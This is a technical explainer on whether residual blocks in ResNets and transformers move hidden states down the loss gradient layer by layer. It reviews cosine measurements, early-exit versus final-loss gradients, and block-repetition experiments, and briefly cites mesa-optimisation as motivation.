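# Do residual blocks move representations down the loss gradient, layer by layer?

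## Residual networks, decoded predictions and what "moving down the gradient" can mean

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer takes in a running array of numbers, computes a change to it, and adds that change. Examples include ResNets, a family of image classifiers from the mid-2010s, and transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) reported in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* that the changes in trained ResNets tend to point downhill on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Later work found something similar in language models. These results have encouraged the view that the layers perform a kind of descent, each taking one more step towards a better answer.

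If that view is right, a trained network contains an optimisation process that runs within a single forward pass, the computation from input to output that produces a prediction. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, coined the term mesa-optimisation for when training produces a model that is itself an optimiser, and warned that the model's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, hypothesised that transformers learn a gradient-based algorithm of this kind when trained to predict the next token.

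### Blocks, states and the readout

The running array is the hidden state. Write $h_i$ for the hidden state that enters block $i$, and $F_i(h_i)$ for the update that the block computes from it. Then

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i).$$

In a ResNet, the state is a grid of feature values over the image, and the update comes from two or three convolutional layers. In a transformer, the state is one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). The update combines attention, which moves information between positions, with a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

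He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, unrolled the formula. In a network of $N$ blocks, numbered from 0, the last state equals any earlier state plus all the updates that follow it:

$$h_N = h_i + \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} F_j(h_j).$$

The sum is exact only if nothing alters the state as it passes a block. The first ResNets applied a nonlinear function after every addition, and a few of their blocks also changed the state's dimensions, so the states before and after those blocks cannot be added. Kaiming He and colleagues later moved the nonlinear function inside the block and tested the effect of altering the state as it passes. When they halved both the passing state and the update in a 110-layer network, its error on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark rose from 6.61% to 12.35%.

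The readout follows the last block. In a language model, it normalises $h_N$ and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, 0.11 if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1.

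When all states have the same shape, an experimenter can apply the readout to an intermediate state such as $h_5$ and skip the remaining blocks. The result is a decoded prediction for that depth. In work on language models, this method is called the logit lens, and it is the simplest of several decoders.

### The gradient with respect to a hidden state

The gradient of a function lists how fast the function rises as each of its inputs grows. Gradient descent lowers the function's value by taking repeated small steps in the opposite direction. In training, the inputs are the network's weights, and each step makes a lasting change to them based on a batch of examples.

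The gradient here is taken with respect to the hidden state, with the weights frozen and a single input. The gradient with respect to $h_i$ describes how the loss would change if the entries of $h_i$ changed slightly. The experimenter does not take a descent step, but checks whether the update the block adds to $h_i$ resembles the step gradient descent would take. This requires little extra computation, because backpropagation already computes hidden-state gradients in order to obtain the weight gradients.

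At the readout this gradient has a simple form, which Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, use to train late layers without backpropagating through the network. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, $y$ the correct token, and $w_k$ the row of the output matrix for token $k$. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the matrix's input is

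$$g = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y.$$

Moving against the gradient means moving towards the row of the correct token and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The formula contains $y$, so computing the gradient requires the correct token, which an experimenter knows but a block in the middle of a forward pass has no access to.

### Early-exit loss and final loss

So far "the loss" has been ambiguous. Let $E(h)$ be the loss from applying the readout directly to a state $h$. The early-exit loss at layer $i$ is $E(h_i)$, and it can go up or down from one layer to the next.

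Engineers also use the term, in a slightly different way. *LayerSkip* (2024), a method for making language models usable after only some of their layers, adds early-exit losses to the training objective, with one output head for all layers. *BitSkip* (2025) does the same in a small 12-layer model and gives the earliest layers the most weight. Both methods deliberately train the network to lower the early-exit loss. In the *LayerSkip* experiments, adding these losses for all layers at every iteration slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. Ordinary training applies the loss to $h_N$ alone, so a steady fall in early-exit loss across the layers of an ordinary network is an empirical finding about that network.

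The final loss is the loss at the network's real output, after all remaining blocks have run. One can still write it as a function of the state at layer $i$. Call it $C_i(h)$: start from $h$ at layer $i$, run blocks $i$ to $N-1$, apply the readout, take the loss. In an undisturbed forward pass every one of these functions returns the same number,

$$C_0(h_0) = C_1(h_1) = \dots = C_N(h_N) = E(h_N),$$

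because each describes the same computation from a different starting point. Suppose a four-block network ends up giving the correct token a probability of one half. Its early-exit losses might run 10.2, 7.5, 8.1, 3.0 and 0.69. Its final loss is 0.69 at all five states. Nobody can observe the final loss falling with depth.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) write the output scores as a function of the state at any given layer plus all later updates. Setting those updates to zero gives the logit lens.

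The two losses also have different gradients. By the chain rule, as He and colleagues showed, the gradient of the final loss with respect to $h_i$ splits into two parts:

$$\nabla C_i(h_i) = \nabla E(h_N) + \Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial h_i}\sum_{j=i}^{N-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla E(h_N).$$

The first part passes straight back through the additions. The second accounts for how a small change to $h_i$ would alter every later update. The early-exit gradient $\nabla E(h_i)$ lacks the second part. It also computes its error from the prediction decoded at layer $i$, whereas the final-loss gradient uses the network's final output.

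Patil and colleagues took six open language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared the true gradient with the one that would result if every later layer passed the state through unchanged. Over the last quarter of the layers, the average cosine similarity between the two ranged from 0.47 in Qwen3-8B to 0.59 in Llama-3.2-3B. In earlier layers it was low and noisy. These are gradients for the weights of the feed-forward networks, and both versions take their error from the final output, so the figures are only indirect evidence about gradients for hidden states. They are still a good reason not to treat a measurement against one gradient as a measurement against the other, especially in earlier layers.

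A downhill update also means something different in each case. For the early-exit loss, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$E(h_{i+1}) \approx E(h_i) + F_i(h_i)\cdot\nabla E(h_i),$$

so a negative dot product predicts that a small update will improve the decoded prediction. The final loss stays put between $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ whatever the sign of the dot product. A negative value of $F_i(h_i)\cdot\nabla C_i(h_i)$ means only that a slight extra push to $h_i$ in the direction of $F_i$, before block $i$ and its successors run, would have lowered the loss at the output. That is a fact about sensitivity, and it records no progress from one layer to the next.

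Jastrzębski and colleagues use one symbol for both the early-exit loss and the final loss. Their expansion requires the early-exit loss. But in the ResNets whose state dimensions change between stages, their classifier fits only the states of the last stage, and they report cosines for blocks in all stages. For blocks in the earlier stages, the gradient is therefore almost certainly that of the final loss.

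### Four claims

"Depth is descent" can stand for at least four claims, in roughly rising order of strength:

1. The decoded prediction improves with depth, which is to say that the early-exit loss falls.
2. Each update meets the half-space condition: the cosine of the angle between $F_i$ and the gradient with respect to $h_i$ is below zero, by however little.
3. Each update is close to steepest descent: that cosine is close to −1.
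4. The block works out its update by a procedure that amounts to computing a gradient.

The literature does not always distinguish the half-space condition from gradient descent. Jastrzębski and colleagues move from the half-space condition to "implementing a gradient descent in the activation space" within one sentence of their conclusion.

If the readout is a linear map followed by softmax, any block that lowers the early-exit loss also satisfies the half-space condition, whatever the block does internally. Cross-entropy is then a convex function of the hidden state, so it never falls below its tangent planes, and any update that lowers it must have a negative dot product with the gradient at the starting point. Real readouts include a normalisation step or a rectifier, which breaks the convexity, so the implication is no longer guaranteed. Even so, negative cosines may add less to the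 evidence of falling loss than they seem to.

The half-space condition is much weaker than steepest descent, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a state has two entries, $x$ and $y$, and the loss is $x^2 + y^2$, a round bowl with its lowest point at the origin. If the state is at (4, 0), the loss is 16 and the gradient points along the $x$ axis.

| Update | Cosine with the gradient | Loss after the update |
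|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 12.25 |
| (−0.05, 0.5) | −0.10 | 15.85 |
| (−0.1, 1) | −0.10 | 16.21 |

The update (−0.5, 0) is steepest descent. The update (−0.05, 0.5) has almost the same length and meets the half-space condition, but it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient and reduces the loss by only about 4% as much. Doubling it to (−0.1, 1) keeps the cosine the same but raises the loss, because the perpendicular part now adds more to the loss than the downhill part removes. The half-space condition guarantees a lower loss only if the step is short enough.

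Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a small cosine between an update and the gradient is easy to misread. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 for a vector of 4,096 entries. A cosine of −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero, far more than chance would explain, but the update would still point 84 degrees away from steepest descent, with only 1% of its squared length along the gradient.

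A cosine far from −1 counts against plain gradient descent, but it does not rule out better optimisation algorithms. If the bowl is stretched so that the loss is $x^2 + 100y^2$ and the state is at (10, 1), the step (−10, −1) lands exactly on the minimum, yet its cosine with the gradient is only about −0.2. Optimisers that correct for curvature take steps of this kind.

A cosine of −1 at every block would tell us the direction of the updates but not how the blocks compute them. According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal algorithm and cannot be determined from its input-output behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so.

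A closer case is a language model completing "The capital of France is". A block that has stored the association between France and Paris could add a vector along the output row for "Paris". If the prediction so far spreads its probability thinly over many tokens whose output rows roughly cancel, that vector points almost exactly against the gradient, even though the block only looked up an association and never computed an error.

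A block doesn't have access to the correct token, which makes it even harder to claim that the block computes the gradient. The average of the readout gradient over all possible correct tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the decoded prediction, is exactly zero, so the decoded prediction alone doesn't give a downhill direction. The information that makes the update point downhill must come from the other tokens in the prompt or from knowledge in the block's weights.

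To show that a block computes a gradient, one would therefore have to identify an objective that the network can evaluate from its input, and then show that the block uses the corresponding error. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that such computation is possible by constructing weights with which one simplified attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent on a squared error over examples whose answers are given in the prompt. The step updates a small linear model encoded in the activations, whose loss is neither the early-exit loss nor the final loss of the transformer that contains it.

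## ResNet image classifiers: the first measurement

The idea that successive layers refine a single estimate is slightly older than the gradient measurements. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) used it in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* to explain why removing almost any one layer from a trained ResNet barely hurts its accuracy. This is surprising on the usual view of deep learning, in which each layer builds more abstract features out of the ones below, because removing a layer should then disrupt all the layers after it. Greff and colleagues proposed that the level of abstraction changes only between stages, which are groups of blocks whose states all have the same shape. Within a stage, the first block makes a rough estimate of a set of features and the other blocks correct it.

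Greff and colleagues expressed this as a condition on the error $a^k - A$, where $A$ is the value that a feature converges to for a given image and $a^k$ is its value after block $k$ of the stage. The error should average zero over images at every block, so the average update should be zero too. They measured the error on 5,000 validation images in a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error averaged close to zero in the first three stages, and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. In the fourth and last stage, the estimates were too low on average.

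The shrinking spread is weak evidence. If $A$ is the value at the end of the stage, the error after block $k$ is minus the sum of the remaining updates, so it will usually shrink as fewer updates remain, whatever the blocks do. The condition also doesn't involve the loss, so updates can average zero and still make the predictions worse.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, came to a similar view from recurrent networks, which apply one operation to their state repeatedly. A ResNet whose blocks all have the same weights is such a network. Liao and Poggio trained weight-sharing ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and the networks kept most of their accuracy. But batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images, worked well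 only with separate statistics for each repetition. Liao and Poggio attribute recurrent computation of this kind to the visual cortex, and they conjectured that very deep networks succeed mainly by modelling it.

Jastrzębski and colleagues defined "refinement" as a network's state moving down the loss surface from one block to the next.

### The Taylor argument

The argument starts at the last block and uses the first-order expansion given earlier: $E(h_N)$ is approximately $E(h_{N-1})$ plus the dot product of the last update with the gradient $\nabla E(h_{N-1})$. The term $E(h_{N-1})$ is itself a loss after an update, so the same expansion applies to it, and so on back to layer $i$:

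$$E(h_N) \approx E(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{N-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla E(h_j).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, from which Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that it pushes the dot products on the right below zero, so that the loss falls gradually between $h_i$ and $h_N$.

Each expansion drops a remainder of about $\tfrac{1}{2}F_j^\top H F_j$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The dot product grows linearly with the length of the update and the remainder grows with the square of that length, so the approximation holds only for short updates.

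For example, suppose a state has two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the probability of the correct class. At the state (0, 0), that probability is one half, the loss is 0.693 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0). A block adds the update (0.2, 0.4). The update's dot product with the gradient is −0.1 and the cosine between them is −0.45, so the first-order expansion predicts a loss of 0.593. The actual loss is 0.598. If the update is ten times longer, (2, 4), the cosine is still −0.45, but the predicted loss is −0.307, which is impossible because cross-entropy cannot be negative. The actual loss is 0.127.

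Even when updates are short, the argument has a larger gap. Training acts on $E(h_N)$, which constrains the sum of the dot products but not each one. In the earlier four-block example, the second block raises the early-exit loss from 7.5 to 8.1, and the ordinary training objective doesn't penalize this increase as long as the final loss is low. The expansion makes it plausible that most blocks in a network with short updates lower the loss, but whether every block does has to be measured.

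In an appendix, Jastrzębski and colleagues also compare a residual update with an ordinary training step. If the first layer computes $h_0 = Wx + b$ for an image $x$, then one gradient step of size $\eta$ on $W$ and $b$, using that image alone, shifts $h_0$ by $-\eta(\lVert x\rVert^2 + 1)$ times the gradient with respect to $h_0$. A residual update directly opposite the gradient therefore changes the state in the same way as a training step on that image would. They state this equivalence for any update at an obtuse angle to the gradient, but their algebra shows it only for updates directly opposite the gradient.

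### Cosines and update sizes in four networks

They measured the update-gradient cosine in four kinds of ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

| Network | Residual blocks | Channels | Between stages | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 3 stages of 18 | 16, 32, 64 | convolution | 1.7 million |
| Single-representation | 10, all with one state shape | 100 | (one stage) | 1.8 million |
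| Average-pooling | 3 stages of 10 | 150 | 2×2 average pooling | 12.2 million |
| Wide | 3 stages of 4 | 160, 320, 640 | convolution | 45.7 million |

The researchers designed the single-representation and average-pooling networks themselves. Each has only one convolution outside its residual blocks, so the blocks have to do almost all of the computation.

The average cosine was negative in every block of all four networks, on both training and validation images. It was most negative in the late blocks, especially those of the deeper networks. Jastrzębski and colleagues report a value of about −0.1 for the last block of ResNet-110. Because these are averages over images, a block with a negative value may still have updates that point up the loss gradient for many individual images.

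The consistent sign of the cosines over all blocks, four architectures and two datasets is better evidence against chance than the size of any one cosine. The last-stage states of ResNet-110 have 4,096 entries (8 × 8 positions with 64 channels each), so by the earlier calculation a cosine of −0.1 would lie six standard deviations from zero. That calculation overstates the evidence against chance, because the readout averages each channel over the 64 positions, which makes the early-exit gradient nearly the same at every position where the rectifier is active. If the update is also nearly uniform across positions, the comparison is effectively between two lists of 64 numbers, and cosines of magnitude 0.125 are common by chance.

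The length of the updates varied much more than their sign. In the single-representation and average-pooling networks, the first few blocks produced updates up to twice as long as the state they were added to, and this ratio fell steadily with depth. The pattern was milder in ResNet-110 and the wide network, whose extra convolutions between stages also transform the state. During training, the ratios in the last stage tended to rise.

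Removing single blocks gave consistent results. Single-representation and average-pooling networks lost most of their accuracy without their first block, while removing most late blocks made little difference. When Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually from one block to the next. They concluded that early blocks, or the convolutions between stages in ResNets that have them, change the representation, and late blocks refine it.

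In the first blocks, an update twice as long as the state is far outside the range where a first-order Taylor expansion is reliable, so a negative cosine is almost no evidence about whether the loss went down. The Taylor argument is strong only for the late blocks, whose updates are short and make small improvements to a prediction that earlier layers have mostly determined.

### Which loss the gradient belongs to

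The main plots cover every block of every network, including blocks in the early stages, where the states have the wrong number of channels for the classifier. In ResNet-110, the classifier takes 64 channels, but the first two stages have 16 and 32. The gradient for those blocks must therefore be the gradient of the final loss.

Further plots in the appendix track the cosine over the course of training, but only for blocks in the last stage. For these plots, Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the classifier directly to each hidden state, which gives the early-exit gradient. The single-representation network has only one stage, so the plots cover all ten of its blocks. The early-exit cosines were also consistently negative.

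These early-exit cosines test the Taylor argument directly, but they add little to the accuracy results, since accuracy after each of the same blocks also rose gradually.

The final-loss gradient tests something else, and a thought experiment makes it concrete. Take the output of block $i$ and feed it into block $i$ again before going on to block $i+1$. The loss at the output is then $C_i(h_i + F_i(h_i))$, and its first-order expansion is

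$$C_i\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big) \approx C_i(h_i) + F_i(h_i)\cdot\nabla C_i(h_i).$$

The last term is the dot product that is normalized to give the cosines in the main plots. When it is negative, the first-order prediction is that running block $i$ twice would lower the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this prediction on the last block of ResNet-110.

### The last blocks, and the last block repeated

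Before repeating anything, they looked at which images the last five blocks of ResNet-110 affect. They focused on borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Overall accuracy and loss hardly changed across these blocks, but many borderline images went from wrong to right at the next block. The entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, fell for every group of images.

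As predictions on the borderline images improved, the loss rose on images that the network already classified correctly. On the training set the loss fell at all five blocks, but on the test set it rose after the last one. The last block, which is the clearest case of a negative average cosine, therefore makes the average prediction on new images worse.

Jastrzębski and colleagues then ran the last block 20 more times. Done naively, this made the activations explode, and the cosine stayed negative for only the first two extra steps. They therefore multiplied the block's output by a scaling factor, which kept the state close to where it had been. With scaling, the cosine stayed negative at all 20 steps. Averaged over four trained networks, the results were:

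| Measure | Before | After 20 extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy on borderline test images | 43% | 53% |
| Test loss | – | higher |

The test set had 51 borderline images on average, so the gain of ten percentage points comes to about five images out of 10,000. The training loss was already close to zero. The experiment does show that the last block's direction remains useful for fitting the training data beyond the single step it was trained for, if someone shortens the steps by hand.

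The training loss may fall while the test loss rises because the block mostly increases the network's confidence in whichever class is already ahead. This lowers the loss on the training set, where the network is confident in the correct class for nearly every image. On the test set, some leading classes are wrong. If the probability of the correct class on one such image drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss rises by 0.69. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 0.995 on another image lowers the loss by only 0.005, so it takes more than a hundred such images to offset one confident mistake. The falling entropy also fits this explanation. The borderline images fit it less well, because the block corrected more answers there than it spoiled, and increasing confidence in the leading class cannot correct any.

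### Sharing weights between late blocks

If late blocks take steps down the same loss surface, they should be largely interchangeable. Steepest descent on the early-exit loss would be strictly recurrent, because every layer would apply the same function, $-\eta\nabla E$. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-110 in which all blocks from the fifth onwards within a stage shared the same weights.

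The plain version fitted the training data worse than an ordinary ResNet-110 and did worse on validation images than ResNet-38, an unshared network with about the same number of parameters. Repeating one operation made the activations, and with them the gradients, explode at the start of training. This result conflicts less with Liao and Poggio's than it appears to, because they compared shared networks with unshared ones that had fewer blocks.

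The remedy was also close to that of Jastrzębski and colleagues, who gave each repetition its own batch-normalisation statistics and its own learned scale and shift, with the scale starting at 0.1. Of these changes, the separate statistics mattered most.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
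| ResNet-110, shared | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-146, shared | 0.57 million | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| ResNet-182, shared | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-110, unshared | 1.73 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

At an equal number of parameters, the extra steps improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the shared ResNet-110 did slightly worse than ResNet-38, and only the longer versions did slightly better. Adding more repetitions improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 but reduced it on CIFAR-10. The unshared ResNet-110 beat every shared network on both datasets, by more than 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. Its late blocks evidently learn something that one repeated block doesn't capture, even with separate normalisation at each step.

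The cosines followed much the same trend in the shared networks as in the unshared ones, so a negative cosine doesn't indicate whether the blocks repeat one operation or each do something different.

### Networks built to descend

Jastrzębski and colleagues noted that their finding resembles gradient boosting, a method that builds a predictor by adding small corrections one at a time, each chosen to reduce the remaining loss. Two papers from the same period based training methods on this similarity. In both, the way the network is built makes the loss decrease with depth.

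Boosting trains a series of weak classifiers, each with extra weight on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them into a strong one. Huang, Ash and colleagues (2017) applied this to the blocks of a ResNet in *Learning Deep ResNet Blocks Sequentially using Boosting Theory*. Their algorithm, BoostResNet, trains one block at a time together with a linear classifier on the block's output, then reweights the examples and moves on to the next block. At the end, it discards all the classifiers except the last.

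The theory needs every block to make some progress. In the two-class case, let $m_t$ be the weighted average of the label, +1 or −1, times the score from the classifier at depth $t$, which lies between −1 and 1. A perfect classifier has $m_t = 1$. The main condition is that, for some fixed positive number $\rho$,

$$m_{t+1}^2 \ge m_t^2 + \rho\,(1 - m_t^2),$$

so each block must close at least the fraction $\rho$ of the gap that remains between $m_t^2$ and 1. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and $m_t^2$ has reached 0.5, the next block has to bring it to at least 0.55. Together with a further condition on how the errors of successive classifiers are related, this lets Huang and colleagues prove that the training error falls exponentially with the number of blocks. The proof applies to networks that satisfy the conditions. It gives no reason to think that a ResNet trained end to end, with a single classifier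 at the top, would satisfy them at every block. Nor does it require the updates to point in any particular direction relative to the gradient.

Nitanda and Suzuki (2018), in *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception*, imposed the direction as well. Ordinary gradient boosting corrects the predictor's output scores directly. Their method, ResFGB, corrects the features on which a linear classifier operates. In a simplified version of the problem, where the loss is a fixed function $r$ of the features, one step of gradient descent turns the features $\phi_t(x)$ into

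$$\phi_{t+1}(x) = \phi_t(x) - \eta\,\nabla r(\phi_t(x)).$$

This is a residual block with $F = -\eta\nabla r$. Stacking such blocks gives a residual network in which the cosine between each block's update and the gradient is −1 by construction.

Nitanda and Suzuki present the formula as a mathematical explanation of the view that ResNets are optimisers. It shows that gradient descent on features produces a network with the form of a ResNet, but this doesn't imply that a ResNet performs gradient descent, since almost any sequence of small corrections also has that form.

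The full method, ResFGB, has no label for a new image, and the gradient computed from the training data is zero for any image outside the training set. ResFGB therefore needs a smoothing step to carry gradients from the training images over to new ones. At test time, its layers apply an estimate of the downhill direction that was stored in their weights during training. So even in a network built for descent, a block doesn't compute the gradient of a new image's loss. An ordinary ResNet with negative cosines on validation images must likewise have learned directions that carry over to new images, though its training didn't explicitly require them to be gradients.

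### Later experiments on vision models

Later research on ResNets has mostly examined the path of the hidden state and what happens when blocks repeat. *Residual Alignment* (2024) reports that in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the successive states of an image lie roughly on a straight line at equal distances. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, the steps would get shorter as the prediction approached the correct class, because the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks. Equally long steps can still all lower the loss, but something other than the size of the remaining error must determine their length.

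In *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?*, Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2024) come closest to repeating the block experiments. They consider a method iterative only if it repeats an operation and converges, so that further repetitions don't change the answer.

A ResNet can implement such a method. Lippl and colleagues give the example of recovering two numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ from their multiples $x_1 = \alpha_1 z_1$ and $x_2 = \alpha_2 z_2$. A hand-built block keeps $x$ in the hidden state, computes the error $\alpha_i \hat z_i - x_i$ of its current estimate, and adjusts the estimate by a fraction of that error, in the direction that reduces it. The block can compute the error in this task because the objective can be evaluated from the input alone. But when they trained a small ResNet on the same task, it learned a different method.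 Its estimate moved towards the answer at a roughly constant speed, and overshot when they repeated the last block. A recurrent version with shared weights did the same.

They then trained six ResNet-101s on CIFAR-10, with three stages of 16 blocks and an error of 5.2%. To handle the mismatch in state shapes, they passed the state after each block to the next stage, skipping only the remaining blocks in its own stage. Accuracy improved smoothly from block to block in all three stages, so the gradual refinement that Jastrzębski and colleagues saw in the last stage also occurs in the earlier ones.

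Next, Lippl and colleagues ran the last block of each stage up to 16 additional times. The error rose whichever stage's block they repeated, but least for the first stage. If the final-loss cosines are negative in these networks, as they were in the similar ResNet-110, repeating a block should lower the loss as long as the step is short enough. The rise in error at full step length agrees with the need for scaling in the earlier experiment. It means that the trained block's step is too long, or turns in the wrong direction too soon, for repetition to continue the descent.

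Lippl and colleagues forced the networks to converge by limiting how strongly a block's update can respond to changes in its input. This kept the output stable when a block was repeated, but it lowered accuracy. Encouraging the blocks to share weights made the networks more iterative but did not improve their accuracy or reduce the number of examples they needed, even on images of partly hidden digits, where recurrent processing had helped in earlier work. Ordinary ResNets overshoot when a block is repeated, and this seems to be part of how they reach their accuracy in a fixed number of layers.

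Lippl and colleagues measured classification error throughout, not the update-gradient cosine. No one seems to have published a repeat of the cosine measurement in vision models since 2017, though there is one in a language model, Pythia 6.9B.

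## The same measurement in a language model, Pythia 6.9B

Pythia 6.9B is an open language model with 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 entries per token. In an appendix to their tuned lens paper, Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement that Jastrzębski and colleagues had made on ResNets, this time on Pythia 6.9B. They reasoned that the Taylor argument should hold for any network with residual connections because it uses nothing specific to images.

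They ran the model on about 16 million tokens from the validation set of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. For each sequence and layer, they joined the updates at all 2,048 positions into one vector of 8,388,608 entries, did the same for the gradients, and computed the cosine between the two vectors. This gave roughly 8,000 cosines per layer.

At every layer, the cosine was below zero at least 95% of the time, and its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. To see what chance would produce, Belrose and colleagues drew 250 random Gaussian vectors of the same length and computed the cosine for every pair. Almost all of the model's cosines were below −0.0006, compared with only 5% of the random ones.

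Unlike the ResNet averages, these figures give a minimum share of cases in which the cosine is negative. The cosines are closer to zero than the −0.1 in ResNet-110's last block.

### An ambiguity in the gradient

It is unclear which gradient Belrose and colleagues used. Their appendix defines the loss as the final linear classifier followed by a loss function, applied to a hidden state. This is the early-exit loss, except that the definition omits the normalisation step before Pythia's output matrix. But they also describe the experiment as a reproduction of the ResNet one, whose main plots almost certainly use the final-loss gradient. That gradient is also easier to compute, since one backward pass gives it at all 32 layers, while the early-exit gradient needs a separate readout at each layer. The Tuned Lens software guide, *Training and evaluating lenses*, doesn't mention a gradient measurement.

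In a transformer, unlike in an image classifier, the two gradients at a token cover different predictions. The early-exit gradient reflects only the prediction of the next token, because the readout treats each position separately. The final-loss gradient also includes the effect on later predictions, because later positions attend to this one. For example, an update that stores a character's name for use fifty words later could point against the final-loss gradient without improving the prediction decoded at its own position.

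No one seems to have published a repeat of this measurement on a newer language model. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (2024) comes closest, but it uses GPT-2, which is older than Pythia. It tracks the early-exit loss on a set of idioms and reports that nearly every layer's update lowers the loss on average. This makes negative early-exit cosines likely in GPT-2, but the experiment did not measure them.

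Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured gradients with respect to hidden states in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared these gradients with "persona vectors", which are directions in the hidden state associated with traits such as malice. They did not compare the gradients with the layers' own updates.

The calculations that follow start from the Pythia figures, but they do not come from Belrose and colleagues.

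### Whole sequences and single tokens

Let $F_t$ and $g_t$ be the update and the gradient at position $t$ of a sequence. The cosine for the whole sequence is

$$\frac{\sum_t F_t\cdot g_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert F_t\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2}},$$

so its sign depends only on the sum of the dot products at the individual tokens. A sum over 2,048 tokens can be negative almost every time even if the tokens themselves are close to evenly split.

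Suppose the dot product at each token follows a bell curve whose mean is a tenth of a standard deviation below zero. About 54% of tokens then have a negative dot product. If the tokens are independent, the sum over a sequence of 2,048 tokens has a mean 2,048 times as large as a single token's, but a standard deviation only about 45 times as large. The mean of the sum is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations below zero, and the representations move up the loss gradient in only about three sequences in a million.

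By the same reasoning, the published figure of 95% of sequences going downhill requires just over 51% of tokens to do so, if tokens are independent. They are not, because neighbouring tokens share a context. If a sequence contained only as much independent information as 200 separate tokens, the required share would be about 55%.

Most tokens could even move uphill while the sequence as a whole moves downhill. Gradients are large where the prediction is badly wrong and close to zero where the model is confident and right, so a few difficult tokens can dominate the sum. If 200 tokens have a dot product of −10 and the other 1,848, or 90%, have +1, the total is −152.

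Training minimises the average loss over text, and a whole sequence is a reasonable unit for a claim about that average. A claim that each layer improves most individual predictions would need cosines for individual tokens, which are easy to compute. Grant and colleagues computed a cosine at each token before averaging.

### The random baseline

The cosine between two random vectors of 8,388,608 independent entries has a standard deviation of 0.00035, so a cosine of −0.05 is about 145 standard deviations from zero. For a single token, with 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is 0.016, and the same cosine is only about three standard deviations from zero. When all tokens have updates of the same length and gradients of the same length, the cosine for the sequence is the average of the cosines for the tokens. The sequence's cosine is more standard deviations from zero entirely because it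 averages over 2,048 tokens.

Gaussian vectors also spread their length evenly over all dimensions, which real updates and gradients may not do. Let $p_j$ be the share of an update's squared length in dimension $j$, and $q_j$ the corresponding share for the gradient. If the signs of the entries are random and independent, the cosine at one token has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j p_j q_j}.$$

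If the vectors are spread evenly across dimensions, the standard deviation for a single token is again 0.016. If two of the 4,096 dimensions each hold a quarter of the squared length of both vectors, it rises to 0.35. For a sequence of 2,048 independent tokens, it would then be 0.008, and five per cent of chance cosines would fall below −0.013, which is about twenty times as far from zero as the published threshold.

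It is also doubtful that the tokens are independent. A layer might add nearly the same constant to one dimension at every token, and the gradient in that dimension might nearly always have the opposite sign. If this dimension holds 10% of the update's squared length and 1% of the gradient's, it alone contributes about −0.03 to the cosine of every sequence. Such an update would still point down the loss gradient, for instance by correcting a general bias towards certain words. But the correction would be the same whatever the text, which is much less interesting than finding that a layer improves its prediction in response to the text.

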